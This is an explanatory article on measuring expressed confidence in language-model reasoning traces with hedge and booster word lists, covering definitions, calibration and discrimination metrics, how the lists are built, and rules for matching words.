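# Measuring expressed confidence in AI reasoning text with word lists: how certainty scores are built and how valid they are

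## What a certainty score measures

People show how firmly they commit to a claim with words of doubt, such as "perhaps", "might" and "it seems", and words of assurance, such as "clearly", "definitely" and "without a doubt". Large language models use the same words, and many models now write out a long working text before they answer. Researchers have begun to count these words in the working text and turn the counts into a certainty score, a single number for how confident the text sounds. Some use the score to pick out answers that are likely to be wrong, and others use it to track how sure a model sounds from one round of work to the next.

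Suppose someone asks a model twice whether 391 is prime. The first time, the model writes: "Perhaps 391 has a small factor. It might be divisible by 17. 17 times 23 seems to give 391, so it is probably not prime." The second time, it writes: "Clearly 391 has a small factor. It is obviously divisible by 17. 17 times 23 definitely comes to 391, so it is certainly not prime."

Both runs use the same arithmetic and reach the same correct answer. Each text is 25 words long. The cautious one contains four words of doubt and the emphatic one four words of assurance, so a score that subtracts doubt from assurance gives −16 per 100 words for the cautious text and +16 for the emphatic one. This 32-point gap shows that the emphatic text sounds surer, but so far little else. The scores alone don't show why the texts differ. The model may have been less certain in the cautious run, but the gap could also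 be due to chance, since models choose their words partly at random, or to a prompt that asked for a modest tone.

### The basic terms

A reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Some companies show users only a shortened version, called a thought summary, and counting words in it measures the summary's wording rather than the full trace's. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, and a booster is one that strengthens it. A lexicon is the fixed list of words and phrases that a method counts, and a certainty score is any number computed from counts of hedges, boosters or both.

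Real lexicons can be very short. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has twelve hedges, such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and seven boosters, such as "obviously" and "undoubtedly". *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), on groups of models that annotate text over several rounds, uses 70 hedging expressions, including whole phrases like "from what I gather", and 65 expressions of certainty. Papers also calculate their scores differently. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), on training models to reason towards the best explanation, measures uncertainty by counting every hedge in the trace and leaves out boosters. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues used the share of sentences that contain at least one hedge. On that measure, the cautious text about 391 scores 100% and the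 emphatic one 0%.

### Five quantities that go by the name of confidence

A certainty score tries to measure expressed certainty, which is how sure a text sounds to a competent reader. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give a usable definition of a closely related concept, perceived decisiveness. It is the probability that someone would assign to a claim based only on the response.

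Elicited confidence is the percentage or grade a model gives when asked how sure it is.

Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer. It can't be observed directly, so researchers estimate it from token probabilities (the probabilities the model assigns to each next word or word piece), from the model's internal states, or from agreement across repeated samples. Yona and colleagues sampled 20 further answers to the same question, calculated the fraction that contradicted the original answer, and subtracted that fraction from one. If 5 of the 20 contradict it, the estimate is 0.75.

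Accuracy is how often the answers are right. A single answer is only right or wrong, so accuracy belongs to a set of answers.

The impression left on a reader is how likely that reader thinks the answer is to be right after reading the text. It differs from expressed certainty because readers also rely on their own knowledge and their trust or distrust of machines. A reader can therefore agree that a text expresses great certainty and still not believe it.

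The two texts about 391 already separate two of these quantities. Agreement across samples depends on the other answers the model gives to the question, and both texts end in the same answer, so both get about the same internal confidence. (Token probabilities taken at the end of each text could still differ.) The certainty score moves by 32 points and this estimate of internal confidence hardly at all. Invented cases for all ten pairs are easy to find:

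| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Expressed certainty and elicited confidence | A trace full of "maybe" ends with "Confidence: 95%". |
| Expressed certainty and internal confidence | A model states a birth year flatly, and half of its repeated answers give other years. |
| Expressed certainty and accuracy | "391 is clearly prime." |
| Expressed certainty and reader's impression | A doctor reads a wrong diagnosis in a very assured tone and rejects it. |
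| Elicited confidence and internal confidence | A model writes "90%" every time, while its answers scatter. |
| Elicited confidence and accuracy | A model gives 90% on a hundred questions and gets thirty right. |
| Elicited confidence and reader's impression | A website hides the model's "40%", and visitors trust the fluent answer above it. |
| Internal confidence and accuracy | A model repeats the same popular misconception in all 20 samples. |
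| Internal confidence and reader's impression | All 20 samples agree, but a user distrusts the answer because it is so short. |
| Accuracy and reader's impression | A correct answer to a counter-intuitive probability puzzle strikes most people as wrong. |

Some of these gaps are large. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two reasoning models from early 2025, to give a confidence between 0% and 100% for every answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the models were right 8.6% and 9.2% of the time. Their calibration errors, roughly the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, were 78.1% and 84.6%. The median reasoning trace had a hedge in about 20% of its sentences on this exam, compared with about 10% on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems of which the models solved around 70%. Hedging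 was therefore more common on the harder set, even though stated confidence was still far too high. This is a reason to measure wording as well as stated confidence, but it doesn't show that wording is a good guide to any single answer.

Wording can also fail to match a model's internal confidence. Yona and colleagues found that models gave unhedged answers even when repeated samples disagreed. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, and found that internal confidence barely differed from one hedge to another.

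*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of three models with the models' own confidence. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated than the models', but the gap narrowed when the researchers chose the type of explanation to fit the model's confidence. Changing the explanation can therefore change what people believe about an answer even when the model stays the same, so expressed certainty is worth measuring even where it is a poor guide to the model.

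Faithfulness is another separate property, the extent to which stated reasoning or confidence matches what produced the answer. A trace may express the model's confidence accurately but omit the hint in the question from which the model took its answer.

### Where the method comes from

The word "hedge" had a somewhat different meaning when it entered linguistics. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used it for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", so his list includes "very" and "really" as well as "roughly" and "somewhat". He was studying categories with blurred edges. English speakers will say that a chicken is "sort of" a bird, for example, but not that a robin is, because a robin is a more typical bird. Hedges in this sense describe how well a thing fits a category, and a speaker can be entirely certain that something fits only partly.

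Current lexicons still include hedges in this older sense. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues cite Lakoff, and their list of hedges includes "essentially", "basically", "virtually" and "mostly", all of which are also on his list. The sentence "the function is essentially linear" may express no doubt about the function, and counting it as doubtful confuses approximation with uncertainty.

The pairing of hedges, as signs of doubt, with boosters, as signs of certainty, owes much to research on academic writing. Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, studied 56 research papers from eight disciplines and interviewed expert informants. The use of hedges and boosters varied widely between disciplines, which Hyland attributed to each community's conventions. If the same is true of the text models learn from, some of the difference between a model's traces in two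 subjects will reflect writing conventions rather than differences in confidence.

Computational linguists then tried to find hedges automatically. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which 23 teams built systems to detect uncertain statements in biological papers and Wikipedia. The organisers graded how well the systems classified sentences with an F-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are uncertain) with recall (the share of uncertain sentences that are flagged). The best score was 86.4 out of 100 on biology and 60.2 on Wikipedia. Most of these systems had learned from thousands of hand-labelled sentences, which a simple word list does not do, so the gap suggests that a list made for one kind of text may work poorly on another if it is left unchanged.

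The Wikipedia half of the competition also shows that how a word is classified depends on the purpose of the list. Its annotators looked for "weasel words", which give an impression of substance while remaining vague or unsupported, and "clearly" and "obviously" were typical examples. The same two words are boosters in the lexicon of *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Farkas and colleagues add that a word from their lists is not always a weasel cue, since its context may justify it.

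The closest precursor of the certainty score is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program psychologists developed to analyze human writing. LIWC compares a text with fixed dictionaries and reports the share of words that falls into each category, including one for tentative words and another for words of certainty. The same procedure can be applied to a reasoning trace, but this assumes that the words express certainty and doubt there much as they do in human writing.

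### Why it appeals for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It can produce far more text than anyone will read, but a word count runs over all of it in seconds. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues point out that the method treats the trace as plain text, so it doesn't require running the model again or having access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

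The alternatives take more work than counting words. Yona and colleagues needed 20 additional answers per question and a second model to judge which of them contradicted the first. That is practical for a short factual question. For an agent that has spent two hours changing files and sending messages, repeated sampling would mean running the whole job again for each sample, possibly with real consequences each time. Eliciting confidence takes little compute, but somebody has to ask the model, and the question becomes part of what it responds to. Counting words doesn't require questioning the model, and it works on old logs from runs in which nobody thought about confidence.

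A word-list score is also easy to inspect, because anyone who doubts it can look up which words produced it. Another option is to have a trained classifier grade certainty sentence by sentence. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) does this for models' explanations, using a classifier that Pei and Jurgens published in 2021. A classifier can take context into account, but it is a second model, with errors of its own that are harder to trace to a cause.

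### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or swaps its interchangeable parts. A counting program always gives the same number for the same text and lexicon. A harder test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one reasonable list of hedges with another. Whether scoring a second trace from the same model is also a test of reliability depends on what the scores are supposed to describe. The scores of −16 and +16 for 391 can each describe one text, but they are a very unreliable measurement of how sure the model is about 391.

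Construct validity is how far a measure captures what it is named after, rather than something that merely goes with it. A measure can be perfectly repeatable and still lack it. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, checked by hand how LIWC had coded a small sample of online posts by eight users. For some categories, precision fell as low as 49.6% and recall as low as 41.7%. At the lowest precision, about half of the words LIWC assigned to a category did not belong there, and it would make the same mistakes on every run.

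Such errors can easily occur in reasoning traces. For example, "may" is on almost any list of hedges, but in a proof, "We may assume that n is even" expresses permission rather than doubt. Difficulty is the more serious confounder. Models hedge more and give more wrong answers on hard problems, so a score could track difficulty while appearing to measure confidence. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results.

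### Calibration and discrimination

Two other properties, calibration and discrimination, describe how a score relates to whether answers are correct. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If calibration is good, about 80% of answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale.

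The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by their stated confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin *B<sub>m</sub>* one takes the average confidence, conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*), and the share of answers that are right, acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*). The ECE is the average distance between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

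$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The figure depends on the bins and on the weights, so a study should state both.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a small set, it can be computed by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, counting each tie as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

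In a hypothetical set of four answers, two are right, with confidences of 0.98 and 0.96, and two are wrong, with confidences of 0.94 and 0.92. Both right answers score higher than both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. With bins of ten percentage points, all four answers fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.95 but only half the answers are right. The ECE is therefore 0.45, which is very poor. (With a separate bin for each answer it would be 0.48.) Someone who took the confidences at face value would accept all four answers and be wrong half the time, although knowing to accept only answers above 0.95 would prevent every mistake.

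If all four answers instead had a confidence of 0.50, the confidences would be perfectly calibrated. The ECE would drop to zero because half the answers are right. But the confidences would be useless for telling which answers to trust, since every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

For many confidence scores, the two properties are only weakly related in real data, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). In the paper's example, a model that relied on a well-calibrated signal would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. The paper also cites an average AUROC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of model and task, for semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

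Researchers can compute AUROC from raw certainty scores because it depends only on their order. ECE compares probabilities with the share of right answers, so researchers must first convert a score such as "minus 16 per 100 words" into a probability, using a conversion fitted on answers already known to be right or wrong.

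## Choosing the text and building the word list

The builder of a certainty score has to choose a text before choosing which words to count, because the same model's writing can sound more certain in one place than in another. Its reasoning may be full of "maybe" and "wait", followed by a single sentence that gives the result without hedging. The four main candidates are the full reasoning trace, a thought summary, the final answer, and the short remarks an agent makes between tool calls (when it runs a search, edits a file or uses some other program).

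### Which text to score

The final answer is the right text for measuring how sure a model sounds to its users, but it often contains very little for a word list to count. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models available in 2023 multiple-choice questions. With a plain prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty, so even a perfect word list would give the other 95% the same score. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%. Full reasoning traces usually contain more such expressions, as in the study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues.

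A thought summary is a poor substitute for the full trace because it can leave out hedges. Suppose a model writes, "Maybe 17 divides it. 17 times 23 is 391, so it does." A summary might shorten this to "Found that 17 divides 391". If someone compares one company's summaries with another company's full traces, they can't tell whether a difference in certainty scores comes from the models or from the kind of text.

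An agent's remarks between tool calls are often the only commentary on its work, but each is very short. "That might be the wrong folder, so I'll look at the other one" has one hedge in 13 words, or 7.7 per 100 words. If the next remark has no hedge, it scores zero. It makes more sense to score remarks together over a stretch of work, such as everything the agent wrote while fixing one bug.

A study should choose which text to score, and score any others separately or not at all. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, for example, models wrote their reasoning and their answer in separately tagged parts, and the researchers graded correctness from the answer alone and reasoning behaviour from the trace alone. In one model, training for correct answers alone raised the average score for uncertainty markers in the trace from 0.87 to 0.92, while training that also rewarded good use of evidence raised it to 1.37. A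 language model assigned these scores. The model's traces became more tentative, but its final answers may have sounded as sure as before.

### What to remove

Much of the text in an agent's log is not the agent's own, and including it can change the hedge rate even when the agent's wording stays the same. Suppose an agent writes 200 words containing eight hedges, a rate of 4 per 100 words. If the log also holds 1,800 words of program output with no hedges, the rate for the whole log is 0.4. If those 1,800 words instead come from a medical leaflet that uses the hedge "may" 36 times, the rate is 2.2.

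The scored text needs to exclude quoted prompts for a similar reason. When a model writes "The user asks whether the bridge might collapse", "might" expresses the user's doubt. Hunter and Grant raise the same objection to LIWC, whose output can't separate the author's own views from those the author attributes to other people.

Code is less clear-cut because error messages and variable names can contain listed words by accident, but a comment such as "this might fail on an empty list" is a real hedge if the model wrote it. It is simplest to drop the code and score the model's own comments separately if they matter.

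Removing text can also introduce errors. Hunter and Grant point out that routine cleaning could count as altering evidence if a text were used in a legal dispute. Few reasoning traces will be used in court, but anyone who wants to check a score will need the original text and the rules for removing parts of it.

Planning remarks are the hardest case. "Maybe I should start with her childhood" expresses doubt about how to write a biography, not about any fact in it. In *Can You Trust What I Think?*, Xu (2026) therefore removed such sentences before looking for doubt. The study used five of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and were trained on the output of a larger model. Each model wrote reasoning traces and biographies for people in FActScore, a benchmark for checking long texts fact by fact.

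Xu split every trace into sentences and had a language model label each one as planning or factual reasoning. Xu discarded the planning sentences and had a language model sort the rest into speculation, low certainty and high certainty, based on their hedges and other expressions of confidence. The method therefore measures expressed certainty with a language model instead of a word list. Xu then broke the traces and biographies into atomic facts, which are short statements that can be true or false on their own, and checked these facts against Wikipedia. Finally, a language model matched each fact in a biography with the sentences in the trace that supported it.

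Facts from high-certainty sentences reached the biography only slightly more often than doubtful ones. They were also more often correct, but only in the models with at least 8 billion parameters. Xu calls the results preliminary and gives no percentages, so the exact size of these differences is unknown. All five models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Facts that a model had marked as speculation in its trace still ended up in its answer, which is a reason not to treat the answer as a substitute for the trace. Xu did not track whether hedges such as "maybe" were kept with those facts, so it is unclear how sure the biographies sounded.

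Dropping planning remarks makes sense for biographies but could be a mistake for agents. "Maybe I should ask before deleting these files" is planning, and it is probably the kind of doubt a supervisor most wants to hear about. A separate score for planning would keep such doubts in the data. But a word list can't tell planning from factual claims, so someone has to label the sentences by hand or use a second model, which makes the method less simple.

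The same study shows why the unit of scoring matters. A biography contains many facts, and a hedge about the year of birth doesn't indicate doubt about the profession, but a single score for the whole trace combines them. The whole trace is a more reasonable unit for a mathematics problem with one answer, although a doubt near the beginning may be settled a sentence later, as with "Maybe 17 divides it" above. Scoring the beginning and the end separately would help show whether doubt remains. Very small units also have a drawback, because most sentences contain no listed word and score zero.

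### Starting from linguistics

One way to build a word list is to fill in the categories of hedges and boosters that linguists have developed over decades. Islam, Xiao and Mercer (2020) did this for interviews with survivors of the Rwandan genocide in *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text*. Their 76 hedge words include verbs ("suppose", "presume"), adverbs ("arguably", "seemingly"), adjectives ("unsure", "unclear"), modal verbs such as "might", and approximators such as "generally" and "usually". They also listed boosters and discourse markers, which are expressions such as "well" and "I mean" that steer a conversation.

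The main advantage of such a list is that people can make it without looking at which answers are right or wrong. If hedges later turn out to accompany errors, the way the words were chosen did not create that link. Every entry also has a stated reason that others can dispute.

The weakness is that the categories describe human communication, where hedges do more than express doubt. Islam and colleagues were looking for tension between interviewer and interviewee, and they describe hedging as a way to avoid criticism or evade a question. A survivor who answers "well, not really" may know exactly what happened. "Usually" often describes how frequent something is rather than how sure the speaker is. A list from this tradition can also leave out expressions common in reasoning traces, such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me double-check".

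### Borrowing an existing list

Using a published list saves work and makes results easier to compare with earlier ones, but it also carries over the list's errors. Islam and colleagues tested their lists, together with rules for ambiguous words, on 3,000 sentences from the interviews. Three researchers had labelled each sentence as hedged or not, and at least two chose "hedged" for 247 sentences. The program found 88.3% of these, but only 32.1% of the sentences it flagged were among them, which works out to 218 of about 680.

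The researchers then counted a sentence as hedged if even one of the three had labelled it so. This brought the total to 604 hedged sentences, raised precision to 57.6% and lowered recall to 64.9%. For 357 of the 604, the other two researchers had seen no hedge, so part of the low precision reflects disagreement over what a hedge is. The recall of 88.3% may overstate how well the lists work, since the test sentences came from the same eight interviews the researchers had studied when they built the lists.

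In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) later applied the hedge list to answers from Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. They counted the listed words in the answers and called the count In-Dialogue Uncertainty. Its average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.53, barely better than guessing. It was more useful for questions that have no answer, and the researchers could detect about half of these with it.

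The poor result of 0.53 could be due to the word list, which was made for translated speech, to the texts, which were final answers, or to the models, which predate today's long reasoning traces. It therefore doesn't show that hedges carry almost no information about errors. Tomani and colleagues wanted to know whether models hedge of their own accord when they are uncertain, and a simple count was enough for a first look.

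LIWC is a much larger borrowed resource, with a dictionary of more than 12,000 words, word stems and phrases. According to Hunter and Grant, its developers drew on texts such as newspaper articles, Twitter posts and old books, none of which closely resembles a reasoning trace. The developers accept that the program misclassifies some words but argue that this matters less when there is more text. For instance, if "mad" means enthusiastic, other positive words will probably surround it. Hunter and Grant reply that this won't always hold, because audience, genre and topic influence which words people choose.

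For reasoning traces, Hunter and Grant's argument is stronger. More text would help if the errors were random, but "we may assume" and "suppose that" recur across proofs, so more text adds more errors in the same direction.

### Weighting the phrases

A simple count adds one hedge each for "probably" and "I have no idea", even though they express different amounts of doubt. Weighting each phrase by the confidence it expresses can correct this. In *Verbal expressions of confidence and doubt* (Wesson and Pulford, 2009), 96 British participants rated 30 phrases on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings ranked the phrases from high to low confidence. Nine of the phrases expressed less confidence in the past tense than in the present. A program that reduces every verb to its basic form before looking it up would lose that difference.

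*Beyond Sentiment* (Rocklage, He and colleagues, 2023) brought weighting to consumer research with the Certainty Lexicon, which scores each phrase from 0 (very uncertain) to 9 (very certain). According to the documentation page *Certainty*, the conversation-analysis software Conversational Featurizer averages the scores of all the phrases it finds. "I'm not too sure" gets 0.7, and "I'm confident that she is on her way" gets 8.4. If nothing matches, as in "My name is Emily", the result is 4.5, the middle of the scale.

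Averaging suits short messages better than long traces. A text whose only match is "I'm not too sure" scores 0.7 whether it is 10 words long or 10,000. The default of 4.5 is also questionable, because people may hear a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the beginning of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time after an expression of certainty such as "I'm certain it's", and almost as often after a plain "The answer is". After an expression of uncertainty, about 90% chose to look it up. This makes it hard to defend a score that puts plain statements halfway between certain and uncertain ones, although reliance is not the same as expressed certainty.

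A single weight also hides disagreement between readers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave each phrase a distribution of scores. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for expressions ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Another model wrote 20 sentences for each expression, adding it to statements such as "The neighbour is home". Nobody can check these statements, so a rater's own knowledge should have little effect. Three smaller models each scored every sentence three times, from 0 to 100, for how confident it sounded. This gives up to 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 scores per expression.

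The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a Beta distribution to them. This is a flexible curve over that range with two parameters, α and β. Its mean μ shows how confident the phrase sounds on average, and its concentration κ shows how closely the scores agree:

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha+\beta, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}$$

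Two phrases can both have a mean of 0.6 but differ widely in spread. If one has α = 12 and β = 8, its concentration is 20 and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.11, so most of its scores lie between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. If the other has α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, its concentration is 2 and its standard deviation is about 0.28, so its scores are scattered over almost the whole range. A list with one weight per phrase would give them the same weight, but someone who saw the distributions might well leave the second phrase out.

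Yeh and colleagues also compared their model raters' scores with an existing set of human ratings. The two agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. However, the models' instructions included human ratings of individual phrases from the same earlier work, so the test was not fully independent. The spread of the 180 scores shows how much three models vary over 20 sentences, which may not match how much human readers disagree.

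Adding up weights also calls for caution because expressions of certainty affect one another. In "it is definitely possible", for example, "definitely" strengthens "possible" but doesn't make the claim sound likely. Because of this, Yeh and colleagues had the models rate the entire text to find out how sure an answer sounded. They used their lexicon to choose phrases for rewriting answers. They also told the raters to score a sentence without hedges towards 100, so "My name is Emily" would come out near the top of their scale but in the middle of Rocklage and colleagues'. Before combining weights from the two sources in one list, researchers have to decide where sentences without hedges belong on the scale.

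### Learning the list from model text

Reading what models write is the surest way to find the expressions they use. Zhou and colleagues put 284 questions to nine models with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. They read answers, noted expressions of certainty and uncertainty, wrote search patterns to find them automatically, and checked random samples of 100 by hand. They did this six times, until accuracy passed 90%. The final list had 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of uncertainty.

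This kind of check is good at exposing false matches but less useful for finding expressions that the patterns missed. Also, 40 of the 49 prompts explicitly asked the models to express how certain they were, and models may use other words when they aren't asked. Zhou and colleagues expect that other researchers may have to adapt the list for different material.

Researchers also have to repeat the work as models change. SelfDoubt, a more recent method, finds its markers automatically, which saves much of the reading. With either approach, a list learned from one model may miss hedging phrases that another model uses, making the second model seem to hedge less than it does.

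### Words that express doubt and words that predict errors

If the traces have been graded, a program can build the word list by comparing wrong answers with right ones and keeping the words that are more common in the wrong ones. The list may predict errors well, but many of its words may have nothing to do with doubt.

In an invented set of 1,000 traces, half are on geometry and half on algebra. The model gets 200 of the geometry problems wrong and 50 of the algebra problems. The word "triangle" occurs in 400 of the geometry traces, equally often in right and wrong ones, and in none of the algebra traces. Of the 400 traces with "triangle", 160 end in a wrong answer, which is 40%. Of the 600 without it, 90 do, which is 15%. "Triangle" therefore predicts errors across the whole set, and any list of words selected for predicting errors would include it, although it expresses no doubt. Within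 geometry it doesn't predict errors, since the error rate is 40% with or without it.

If the next version of the model is better at geometry than at algebra, the same word will shift the certainty score in the wrong direction. Words can also get onto the list by chance. Testing 5,000 unrelated words at the usual 5% significance level produces about 250 false positives on average.

Xu trained a small language model to predict whether a fact in a biography was true. The model did best when it saw the fact together with the matching sentences from the trace, so the trace helped. But features of the fact itself, such as how general it was, also played a major part, so the predictions did not rest on doubt alone. "She was a politician" is easier to get right than the exact date she took office, however firmly each is stated.

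Vanhoyweghen and colleagues list 25 words that predict errors, but someone has to read the text to judge whether each word expresses doubt. A score built from such words is fine if researchers call it an error predictor. If they call it a certainty score and then report that uncertain language goes with wrong answers, the result is circular, because they chose the words for their association with wrong answers.

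Choosing words by their meaning and finalizing the list before looking at the grades is safer. Words that predict errors can still serve as candidates if people who don't know the grades read each one in several sentences and keep only those that express doubt. Words of doubt that don't predict errors should stay on the list, because dropping them would bring the same problem back.

### False matches and missed doubt

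Even a carefully chosen list matches some words that express no doubt and misses doubt expressed in other ways. The following invented trace shows both errors. The list contains "may", "could", "approximately" and "perhaps", and the program ignores capitalization.

| Sentence | Listed word | Does it express doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| The study came out in May 2010. | may | No, it is a month |
| The old sensor could detect changes of 0.1 degrees. | could | No, it is an ability |
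| The average is approximately 3.2. | approximately | No, it is a rounded figure |
| This contradicts the earlier result. | none | Yes |
| Perhaps the units differ. | perhaps | Yes |
| The table gives the values in kelvin. | none | No |

The program flags four of the six sentences, but only one of those four expresses doubt, so precision is 25%. Two sentences express doubt and the program finds one of them, so recall is 50%. The program counts 67% of the trace's sentences as hedged, while a careful reader would count 33%.

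Deleting the three troublesome words would raise precision to 100% on this trace, but the list would then miss real hedges elsewhere, such as "It could be a rounding error". A practical check is to read perhaps 50 matches of each common word in the traces to be scored and see how many express doubt. "May" might do badly in mathematics and well in medicine, and a list meant for both would then need a rule for telling its senses apart. Islam and colleagues wrote many such rules, which count "assume" in "I assume they were responsible" but not in "They have assumed the role of parents". Negated phrases such as "not sure" need their own rules.

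Missed doubt is harder to fix because there is no match to inspect, and the sentence may contain no obvious word to add to the list. Examples are "This contradicts the earlier result", "I get 14 one way and 16 the other" and "The two sources give different dates". Adding "contradicts" to catch the first would also match "This contradicts the assumption, so the theorem is proved", which expresses certainty. The only way to estimate how much doubt a list misses is to read sentences without any listed word and count how many express doubt.

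Boosters also have uses that don't express confidence. "Make sure the file exists" is an instruction, "a certain number of users" leaves the number unspecified, and "clear" in "a clear liquid" means transparent. An error rate for hedges alone is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy of a score that subtracts hedges from boosters.

### A checklist for documenting a list

Anyone who publishes a certainty score should provide enough detail for someone else to rebuild the list and judge it:

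- What the score is supposed to measure. If the aim is to predict errors, say so in its name.
- Which text the score covers, which models wrote it and in response to what prompts, and whether any of it is a summary.
- The unit of scoring, such as a sentence, a fact, a pooled set of remarks or a whole trace.
- Everything removed before counting, with the rules for removing it and a copy of the original text.
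- The complete list with a version number, including phrases, word forms and any search patterns.
- The origin of each entry and the sense in which it counts. Mark approximators such as "roughly" separately, so that others can leave them out.
- For a weighted list, who or what rated the phrases, how many ratings each one received, how much they varied, and what score a text with no match gets.
- Whether anyone had seen which answers were right before the list was final, and which texts served for building it and which for testing it.
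- For each common word, how many matches someone read and how many expressed doubt or assurance. Do the same for a sample of sentences without a match.
- How well the entries hang together in the texts under study. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* suggests testing a custom dictionary's internal consistency, the degree to which its entries rise and fall together, on the very texts it is meant for. High consistency doesn't prove that the words express doubt, since a list of geometry terms would also pass.
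- Known gaps, with example sentences that the list gets wrong.

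## Matching the words and computing the score

Once the text and word list are chosen, a program finds the listed words in the text and a formula turns their counts into a score. Choices in either step can change the score, even for the same text and list.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* documents most of these choices. The researchers took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. They gave the posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, and each returned a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation. The researchers then reworded the posts, asked again, and used a certainty score to see whether the explanations had become more or less confident.

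Their hedges are "seem\*", "appear\*", "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain". Their boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The asterisk stands for any ending.

### Splitting the text

Most formulas divide by the number of words, so the program needs a rule for what counts as a word. The moral-judgment study removes any verdict label from the start of an explanation, converts the text to lower case and splits it at spaces. Under this rule "0.02" is one word, while a program that splits at every punctuation mark would count two. The choice of rule can matter in mathematics, where splitting at spaces makes "x = 3 + 4" five words and "x=3+4" one, but it hardly matters in ordinary prose.

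Splitting text into sentences causes more trouble. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, split reasoning traces at the punctuation that ends a sentence. A careless version of this rule also cuts at the decimal point in "0.02". Bulleted notes without full stops can run together into one very long sentence, and so can speech transcripts. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, analysed 85 interviews with four public commentators and quotes from a 202-word sentence. If the score is the share of sentences with a hedge, one "perhaps" makes all 202 words count as hedged.

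### Finding the listed words

A plain search for the letters "may" also finds them in "maybe", "mayor" and "dismay". If "may" and "maybe" are both on the list, every "maybe" counts twice. The usual solution is to require a word boundary on each side, written as `\b` in most regular expression languages. The pattern `\bmay\b` finds "may", even when a comma follows it, but not "maybe". Boundaries also stop "unlikely" from counting as "likely".

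Wildcards save the work of listing every form of a word, but they can also match unrelated words. "Seem\*" matches "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly". "Appear\*" matches "appears", but also "appearance", which is common in stories about people and rarely expresses doubt. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a narrower pattern that matches only "seem" and "seems", with "seemingly" as a separate entry, so it misses "seemed". The safest way to use a wildcard is to print and read a list of every distinct word it matched in the texts under study.

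Phrases need a further rule because one entry can contain another. If "doubt" is on the hedge list and "no doubt" is on the booster list, a program that searches for each entry separately finds one hedge and one booster in "There is no doubt that B is right". The two cancel out, so the sentence gets a neutral net score. The program should match the longest phrase first and then ignore the words inside it.

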